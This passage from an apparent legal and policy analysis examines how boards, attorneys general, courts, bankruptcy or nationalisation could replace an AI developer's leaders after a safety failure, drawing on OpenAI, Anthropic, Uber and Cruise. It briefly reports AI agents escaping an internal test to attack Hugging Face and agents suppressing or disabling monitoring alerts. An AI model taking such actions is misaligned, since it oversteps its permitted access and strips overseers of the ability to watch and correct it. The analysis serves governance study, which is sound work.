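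The directors had the formal authority to do this, but they controlled little beyond appointments at OpenAI. Microsoft supplied the computing power, had committed roughly $13 billion and held a licence to OpenAI's existing models. It had no seat on the board and heard of the decision only shortly before the public did. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.

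The employees' threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft could give them hardware and the right to go on using the same models. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale looked unlikely to go ahead without him. The directors never gave the staff a detailed account of what Altman had done wrong, and they appointed two interim chief executives in three days. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of the company but lost its researchers.

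Altman returned within days of his dismissal. Toner and McCauley, who testified about the dismissal at a trial in 2026, lost their board seats when he came back, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, concluded that the business had controlled the nonprofit since then, with no sign of the nonprofit controlling the business (Common Dreams, 2025).

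The episode is limited evidence about safety failures, because the directors had not accused Altman of causing an accident. Staff might have been less loyal if he had been dismissed after a public investigation into one. Still, anyone replacing a developer's managers would be wise to secure the computing contracts and talk to the senior researchers before announcing the dismissal.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

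OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to drop that plan. The restructuring they accepted in October 2025 turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

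The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time and Microsoft's 27% stake about $135 billion, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation therefore owned roughly 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, the largest investor. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors while it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointments, so other shareholders might also have a right to remove directors.

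To replace OpenAI's managers, the Foundation's board would change the company's directors, and the new directors would dismiss the executives. No one would have to prove misconduct. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to merge, to sell material assets or to create new voting shares that could elect directors, so investors can't sell OpenAI over the Foundation's objection.

The attorney general of California has a smaller role. The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and he can hire experts to examine the deal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to ask a court to stop a sale he opposed, but the notice period and full documents would help him prepare a lawsuit.

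On safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, and must disregard what shareholders would earn. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve on the board.

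The committee has used some of this power. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data, without any pushback. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, cites this testimony as encouraging. The testimony is also some evidence against Weissman's claim, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control "is illusory". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, told LAist that he expected the committee to play a "pretty active role", although he found it unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight.

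It is much less clear that the committee could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test rather than a release. The memorandum promises the committee the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those words. They might cover a decision to resume testing after agents had taken over an internal server, or only decisions about launching a model. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

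### Who is independent at OpenAI?

Overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. In early September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. If the company's board had neglected the warnings before July, nearly everyone entitled to remove its members would have been deciding whether to remove themselves.

The attorneys general foresaw part of this problem. Their agreements with OpenAI required at least one director besides Kolter to sit only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. However, the company's own board decides whether a relationship is that serious.

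OpenAI probably meets this standard, since Altman is the only director who works there. Not For Private Gain objects that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that OpenAI's website presents as notable customers. A customer may want a safe supplier, but it also wants a steady and cheap one. The rule was designed for ordinary oversight, to guard against directors being too close to management. After a failure, the directors may be among those responsible, and a director with no ties to Altman could still have approved the decisions that led to the failure.

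On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He is a prominent researcher in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and led work on it at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by results they can verify.

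Christiano mentioned only the Foundation's board. If he stays off the company's board, the Foundation would have the two directors outside that board that the agreements require. He has expertise and had left OpenAI years before the failure, so he is a more plausible judge of it than directors who held their seats in May and June. But two directors can't remove the company's board unless enough other Foundation directors vote with them.

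They would also need help. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Any lack of oversight staff seems to be more a choice than a legal limit, because the company must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.

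Investors in an initial public offering could buy many shares without gaining the right to choose directors, as long as the Foundation kept its Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders of Meta and xAI

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose directors. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust gains the right to select and remove more of the directors, and eventually a majority, as certain dates pass and the company reaches funding milestones. Trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic.

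On paper, the trustees are better placed than OpenAI's Foundation to replace a board after a failure. They own no shares, so they would lose no money personally if a public dismissal reduced their company's value. The Foundation held OpenAI stock worth nearly $200 billion in September 2026, which funds its charitable work, and a slump after a dismissal would cost it billions of dollars.

Anthropic's shareholders, however, can change the trust's powers if a large enough majority agrees, and the required majority rises as the trust gains board seats. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the experimental trust went wrong. The same power could also let investors overrule trustees who wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive. If staff threatened to leave, the trustees would face the same trouble as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Nobody knows how they would fare, because they have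 never publicly tried to replace Anthropic's leaders.

Meta has no such body. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of the shares, but his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him around 60% of the votes. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024, although the Future of Life Institute notes that it was still claiming that status in court a year later.

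As Meta's controlling founder, Zuckerberg could replace the head of its AI laboratory without being outvoted, so he would not face one of the obstacles that defeated OpenAI's board. The same control makes it nearly impossible to remove him without his consent, a court order or a new law.

### Suing the directors

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law a shareholder who can't win a vote can sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The claim is hard to win because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. They could show, for instance, that the directors made no attempt to have important risks reported to them, or that they knew of warnings and consciously ignored them. OpenAI's admission that reports from May never reached the leaders in charge of incidents would help a plaintiff show that its system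 was bad, but the directors could reply that they had set up a committee and a reporting line, even if it worked badly.

Winning such a case normally brings the company money but leaves the directors in place. To remove a director, a shareholder or the company would have to file a second lawsuit, in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The director must already have been convicted of a felony connected with the job, or another court must already have ruled that the director was disloyal to the company. The judge must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that the company would suffer irreparable harm if the director stayed. Several generations of AI models could become obsolete before two such lawsuits are finished.

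The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a court to bar someone from serving as a director or officer of a public company, but it must prove that the person committed securities fraud and is unfit to serve. The SEC sought such a bar against Elon Musk in 2018 over his claim that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled, giving up the chairmanship for at least three years but remaining chief executive. An AI developer's executives might face the same remedy if the company lied to investors about a safety failure, but not for carelessness it disclosed honestly.

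### What attorneys general can do under charity law

State officials have more power over OpenAI than over its rivals because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't enforce its purposes themselves, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the Foundation's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". California's Supervision Act makes that state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for protecting charitable assets held there, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere.

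An attorney general who wanted to replace the Foundation's directors would have to prove that they had breached their duties, for example by letting the company put revenue ahead of the mission they are supposed to enforce. The failure at OpenAI doesn't prove a breach by itself. The most useful evidence would be what the safety committee knew in June and what it did next, and much of that is still private. A court that found a breach could order the directors to fulfill their duties or, in a serious case, could replace them. Because the Foundation appoints the company's board, new Foundation directors could then replace the company's leaders without another trial.

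On the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, Weissman urged both attorneys general to take the more drastic step of dissolving the nonprofit and moving its resources to new charitable organisations. Delaware law allows the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. The assets of a dissolved charity must generally go to similar purposes, so neither Altman nor Microsoft could simply take the Foundation's shares.

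Courts are reluctant to dissolve a nonprofit. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its executives' misuse of money. The judge rejected the request in 2022, partly because lesser remedies were available. A jury later found the association's longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, liable, and the judge barred him from paid employment there for ten years.

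Dissolving OpenAI's nonprofit could also backfire. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds the Class N stock. If the court divided the Foundation's wealth among many charities and nobody took over that stock on the same terms, the company's investors might end up choosing the directors. A transfer to a single new charity with a different board would avoid this and give Weissman much of what he wants, a guardian independent of OpenAI's present leaders. However, the new charity would still depend on the value of OpenAI's shares.

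### What California did after the Hugging Face attack

Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI after the attack and, at the end of September, served an investigative subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The title page of his November lawsuit cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not the charity law behind the 2025 agreement (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

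That choice makes the case easier to bring and puts the focus on conduct. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public or broke another law, without examining what each director knew. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds two remedies to those already described: the return of money gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, or giving up profits from the alleged misconduct. The state has also reserved places for up to 100 further defendants it has yet to name, who could in principle include individual managers.

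However, the Unfair Competition Law expressly allows a court to appoint a receiver if one is necessary to stop an unlawful practice. Bonta is not known to have asked for a receiver, and a judge would probably want to see OpenAI disobey an injunction first. Still, California may already be able to change who runs the company after a proven safety violation, without relying on a new AI law or the Foundation.

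Bonta's complaint refers to OpenAI's discovery, reported in early October, that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An injunction that relies on OpenAI's own monitoring would be weak if agents can disable that monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

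Delaware has at least as strong a claim as California to act on the Foundation's governance, because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. In the 2025 agreement, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured advance notice of significant governance changes. She may have pressed OpenAI over the incidents of summer 2026, but she has no publicly known lawsuit as far along as that of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

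### Musk's attempt to remove Altman

Musk, the only plaintiff to have taken a request for Altman's removal to trial, is a competitor. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and later founded xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a money-making business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reports that, in a filing of 7 April 2026, he asked the court to remove both men from their leadership positions and reverse the conversion to a profit-making company. He also wanted about $150 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

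After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk sued in 2024, so the jury had to decide whether the harm he complained of dated from before the cut-off for each of the three counts. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives these cut-offs as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.

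The judgment does not show whether a court would remove an AI executive for betraying a charity, because the case never got that far. Musk announced that he would appeal. A suit over the events of 2026 would not have a similar problem with time limits if someone brought it soon.

Musk's position as a rival would have mattered more if he had won. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk had already tried to gain control in February 2025, when he led investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board refused. A competitor can have a valid complaint about a charity and still be a bad choice to run it. A court that removed Altman would have had to let the existing directors choose his successor or find someone else to do it. Attorneys general, who have no shares in a rival, are easier to trust to request such a removal, although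 voters and party politics can influence them.

### Selling a developer in bankruptcy

A developer that can't pay its debts may change hands whether or not anyone is to blame. The company can file for bankruptcy itself, or unpaid creditors can ask a court to force it into bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the American Bankruptcy Code, the existing managers normally stay in charge at first. A creditor, or the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, can ask the judge to replace them with a trustee by showing fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement. This is one of the few areas of American business law in which a court can remove a company's managers for incompetence alone.

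The managers or trustee can then sell the business. They usually find a first bidder, invite higher offers, hold an auction and ask the judge to approve the winner. The buyer can receive the assets free of most old debts and claims, which makes them worth more. The judge mainly considers whether the sale was honest and brings good value for creditors. The buyer's independence from the people who caused the trouble is at most part of that inquiry.

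A lawful sale can return control of a company to the person who led it during a failure. In 2023, when Anne Wojcicki was chief executive of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which she co-founded, hackers stole data on almost seven million of its customers. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and Wojcicki resigned. Three months later, the judge approved its sale for $305 million to a nonprofit she controlled, which had outbid the drug company Regeneron. A number of states had objected to the sale of people's genetic data without their consent.

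A bankruptcy has already changed who owns part of a frontier AI developer. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned shares in Anthropic when it collapsed in 2022. In 2024, with the court's approval, FTX's administrators sold the stake, by then about 8% of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion. The shares reportedly carried no votes, so the sale did not change Anthropic's leadership.

The buyer of a whole developer could have trouble getting all the rights it needs, because many are licences from others, such as permission to train on a publisher's archive or to use a supplier's software. A debtor can usually transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids it, unless other law entitles the counterparty to refuse a new partner. Courts commonly apply this exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, so the publisher could reject the buyer or demand a new price.

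Computing contracts are often transferable in principle, but someone must first pay what the old company owes, and the buyer must give adequate assurance that it can perform the rest of the contract. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud business, according to Fortune (2025). Very few buyers could credibly promise to take over an obligation of that size. A buyer could decline the contract and negotiate a smaller one, but in the meantime it would have nowhere to run the model weights it had bought.

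Licences the seller has already granted can also limit what the buyer gets. Under the same 2025 deal, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep its rights to such technology if the developer goes bankrupt. A court could therefore sell OpenAI to a new owner while Microsoft, its largest investor, went on using much of the same research. If Microsoft were partly responsible for a failure, the sale would not separate it from the technology.

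### Public ownership

Congress could go further and have the government take over a developer. The president probably can't do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills without legislation, even though a strike threatened production during the Korean War.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, a bill before the Senate, mentions the idea. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. They would pay at least $1 million for each day they refused, or released a model without taking part in the programme.

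Section 5(b)(8) requires the programme to "develop proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence, in brief, as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, equal or surpass people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Congress would receive the options and would have to pass another law to use them, so the clause would not let the Energy Secretary seize anything.

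A safety failure would not trigger the clause either. The bill separately defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly, to include a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended. The attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify. But the programme would test for and report on such incidents, while the option of nationalisation depends on how capable AI has become. The clause would therefore cover a careful developer of a superintelligent model but not a careless developer of mediocre ones.

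If the government took an AI developer for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners just compensation, normally the fair market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, so even a controlling stake would cost more than Congress spends in a year on most federal departments.

Compensation after a safety failure goes to every owner, including those responsible for the failure. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Nationalisation at market value would remove his influence as a shareholder and turn the stake into cash. Courts could recover money from particular people by finding them liable in separate cases, but the takeover itself would not punish anyone. Financially, it is gentler on owners than a long suspension, which can ruin the value of their shares and usually entitles them to no compensation.

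Most of the calls for public ownership in 2026 had other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company so that the public would share in the wealth. Officials in the Trump administration reportedly held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about federal shareholdings or a share of profits. OpenAI proposed that several developers each give the government a 5% stake, according to Not For Private Gain, which raises the concern that OpenAI's portion could come out of the Foundation's holding. A 5% stake would give the government a reason to care about the share price but hardly any say in who runs the company. A 50% stake with ordinary voting rights would let it block almost any choice of directors, but it would need slightly more votes to impose its own choice.

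Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He groups outright government ownership with "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings and profit-sharing, because he thinks both replace competition with political decisions. Officials would have to choose which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also fears for free speech, since people increasingly use AI to find and express ideas. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

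His argument is strong against a permanent state share in the whole industry, because the government would profit from protecting the companies it owned. It is less persuasive against a temporary takeover of one developer after a proven failure, because the rest of the industry would still compete. But temporary takeovers tend to last longer than intended, and most of his objections would apply to a law that set no end date or plan for resale.

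### Is a government that buys AI an independent successor?

The state would lack many of the ties that make a private buyer suspect. If it paid the former owners in cash and dismissed the managers responsible for the failure, neither group would have shares or board seats through which to influence it. Like any successor, it would still depend on the staff who built the models.

However, the American government is also a large customer of AI developers. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon. The Energy Department, which would draft the options for nationalisation under S. 2938, arranged in 2025 to run OpenAI's models at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An agency that relies on a model for daily work has a reason to keep it running while investigators are still asking whether it is safe. The agency may also want abilities that a cautious owner would restrict. The administration's dispute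 with Anthropic in early 2026 arose because the company refused to lift limits on military uses of its models.

Independence rules usually address ties to the people who ran the failed developer, but a government with no such ties could still repeat their mistake because it wanted the same product on the same schedule. Officials who had pressed the developer to weaken its safeguards before the failure might share responsibility for it. A government that both owned the developer and approved its releases would also be judging its own work.

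These problems don't rule out public ownership, since most private candidates would have conflicts of interest too. But a law that allowed public ownership could put the shares in a body that buys no AI services, give a separate agency the power to approve releases, and require the Pentagon and other customers to deal with the developer on published terms.

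## What happened when self-driving developers changed hands or leaders after a failure?

The closest completed cases involve two self-driving car developers. Each had an AI system that killed or badly injured a pedestrian, lost permission to run it on some public roads, and later got new owners or leaders. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a smaller rival, nearly three years after its accident. General Motors (GM) kept Cruise, its robotaxi company, but replaced its leaders. No court or regulator ordered either change.

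### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with driving software made by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). An operator sat behind the wheel to step in if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it, and ATG had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. ATG had also arranged for Volvo's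 own emergency braking to switch off during tests. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that an inadequate safety culture had led ATG to assess risks badly, supervise its operators poorly and do too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine work. ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It rarely reviewed video of its operators, although its few reviews in the year before the crash had caught 18 of them breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, blamed an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according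 to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

Arizona had required very little of Uber. Developers didn't have to apply before testing, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that the state's oversight committee met only twice. Officials told the NTSB that they had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

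The NTSB does not assign blame, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The AI investigator that Arnold and Llerena want would have the same limits if Congress copied this model closely. Arizona prosecutors had to decide who was responsible, and they concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was the only person a criminal court held responsible and was among the most junior people involved, although the NTSB had found serious faults in how the company was run.

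### Back on the road under the same owner

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor ordered ATG's testing rights in the state suspended, and ATG closed its Tempe operation in May. In California, Uber let its testing permit lapse. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the company it would need a new permit and would have to address any findings from Arizona.

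On 20 December 2018 ATG resumed testing on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, with the agreement of Pennsylvania's transportation department. It limited the cars to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash. When the NTSB published its findings almost a year later, ATG had not expanded testing beyond the loop.

By then ATG had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software could anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. ATG had also hired safety managers from outside and separated them from the teams that developed and tested the cars. In ATG's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds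 before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB was more cautious, writing that ATG's plans and its closer supervision of operators had begun to address the problems.

California gave Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, ten months before the sale. Uber made these repairs and obtained the permit with the same chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and the same head of ATG, Eric Meyhofer, as at the time of the crash. Toyota, the parts maker DENSO and SoftBank's Vision Fund also invested a total of $1 billion in ATG in 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

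However, some of the work was unfinished when Uber sold the unit. In May 2019 ATG had told the NTSB that it would need four or five years to complete a safety management system, a formal company-wide method of finding and controlling risks. The NTSB then recommended that ATG finish it. About a year later, Uber agreed to sell ATG to a company that had made no such promise to investigators.

### How independent was Aurora?

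Uber announced the sale on 7 December 2020. Transport Topics (2020) described Uber as downsizing after the pandemic had sharply reduced its revenue, so safety doesn't seem to have been the immediate reason.

Although the deal was described as a sale, Uber gave Aurora $400 million in cash along with ATG, and received 26% of Aurora in return (Tech Brew, *Uber divests future tech bets*, 2020). ATG's employees and outside investors got another 14%. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, so Uber's share was worth about $2.6 billion on paper. Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board.

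Most of the staff moved too. Uber was to transfer 1,200 employees to Aurora, which had 600 (Crowe, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*). If all of them went, two-thirds of Aurora's enlarged staff would have come from ATG. The companies also agreed to work together to put Aurora's technology on Uber's ride-hailing network, a partnership that Aurora's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2020), presented as a way to deliver the product widely.

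Aurora was therefore tied to the company that had run the failed tests through ownership, money, people and technology. Uber stood to gain a quarter of any increase in Aurora's value, and its chief executive, Khosrowshahi, had a say in Aurora's decisions. He had taken over at Uber shortly before ATG removed the second operator from its cars, but the NTSB attributed that decision to ATG and did not say he was involved.

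Uber's ties to Aurora did not give it control, however. It was a minority shareholder with one named seat on the board, and Aurora's founders continued to run the company. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, came from Google's self-driving project. One of his co-founders, Drew Bagnell, had worked at ATG but left before the crash. Meyhofer, the head of the unit, did not join Aurora. The sale therefore put the testing under different managers, though Uber could still profit from it.

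Complete financial separation might have been impossible. Aurora was worth $2.5 billion in 2019, according to Crowe, and the deal valued Uber's unit at about $4 billion. Aurora could hardly have paid that in cash, so it had to offer shares. A regulator that insisted on complete separation would have had to find a much richer buyer, accept a far lower price or let Uber close the unit.

No public safety body had the job of approving Aurora as the buyer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates how vehicles perform, and states decide who may test them on their roads, but neither power covered the ownership of a self-driving developer. A purchase of this size would ordinarily have required notice to the federal antitrust agencies, which review mergers for harm to competition and had no mandate to consider whether Aurora would be more careful than Uber.

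The companies completed the deal in January 2021. Aurora then focused on lorries, and in spring 2025 it began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put a human back in the driver's seat to observe, not to drive, at the request of the lorry manufacturer, Paccar. By early 2026 it had also opened a route between Fort Worth and El Paso.

In May 2025, Uber still had a large holding in Aurora and raised more than $1 billion with notes that investors can exchange for some of those shares. It has also returned to self-driving cars as a distributor. Since 2025, passengers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to use Uber's app to hail cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Forcing a developer to sell a unit would likewise not keep it out of the field unless the order also restricted what it could do next.

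### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her before it stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

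The most detailed account of the next day is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM jointly hired. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. They found an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 am, and more than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met officials later that morning.

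Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second recording from the car's cameras and let it "speak for itself". They would answer questions but not bring up the dragging. In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the recording properly. The officials didn't ask about the dragging, and Cruise's staff didn't mention it.

The DMV disputes that it saw the whole recording; its officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees in the meeting remembered an engineer playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. The lawyers considered this dispute irrelevant, since Cruise should have told the DMV in words about the dragging.

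NHTSA had a copy of the full recording within hours, the DMV on 13 October and the CPUC on 19 October. On the afternoon of 3 October, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched it without interruptions, noticed at once that the car had moved again, and asked about it. The DMV first heard of the dragging from another government agency. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the robotaxi hit the woman, and Cruise kept showing that version after senior staff knew how the accident had ended.

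On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It gave two grounds: the cars were not safe enough around pedestrians, and Cruise had withheld information, which made it harder to judge how safe they were. A developer could therefore lose permission for withholding information as well as for an accident. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide a few days later and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

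Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two conclusions overlap only in part, because the lawyers concentrated on the meetings and the criminal charge concerned a written report. The lawyers had noted that Cruise left such reports mainly to a paralegal with little oversight.

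Still, prosecutors obtained a more serious admission than Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that the company and its owner had hired to investigate. The firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its remit did not cover the safety of the cars. A regulator that had relied on the firm's January findings to decide who was fit to stay might have cleared people whose conduct deserved further review.

### New leaders under General Motors

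Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2023. In mid-December the company dismissed nine other leaders, including the chief operating officer, the chief legal officer and the head of government affairs, and announced that it would cut 24% of its staff. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among employees involved, directly or indirectly, in the briefings.

GM, which owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company at the time, sent its general counsel, Craig Glidden, to run Cruise with Mo Elshenawy, who had been Cruise's head of engineering. An outsider, Marc Whitten, became chief executive in summer 2024. Cruise also appointed a chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, who had worked at Uber's self-driving unit and Aurora. Experienced people in this field are scarce, so a rule against hiring anyone with a connection to a failed developer would exclude some of the best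 candidates.

The dismissals covered the people who had dealt with the regulators but did not extend to GM, which had supervised them. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, who had chaired Cruise's board at the time of the accident, kept her job. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise had largely operated independently of GM, but GM was a client of the firm, and its report does not examine whether GM had pressed Cruise to expand too quickly.

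The DMV had ordered Cruise to correct the deficiencies behind the suspension, but it had not asked for anyone's dismissal. Along with the order, it asked Cruise for a technical explanation of the accident, evidence that the company had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first. This gave Cruise a clearer path back than the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026.

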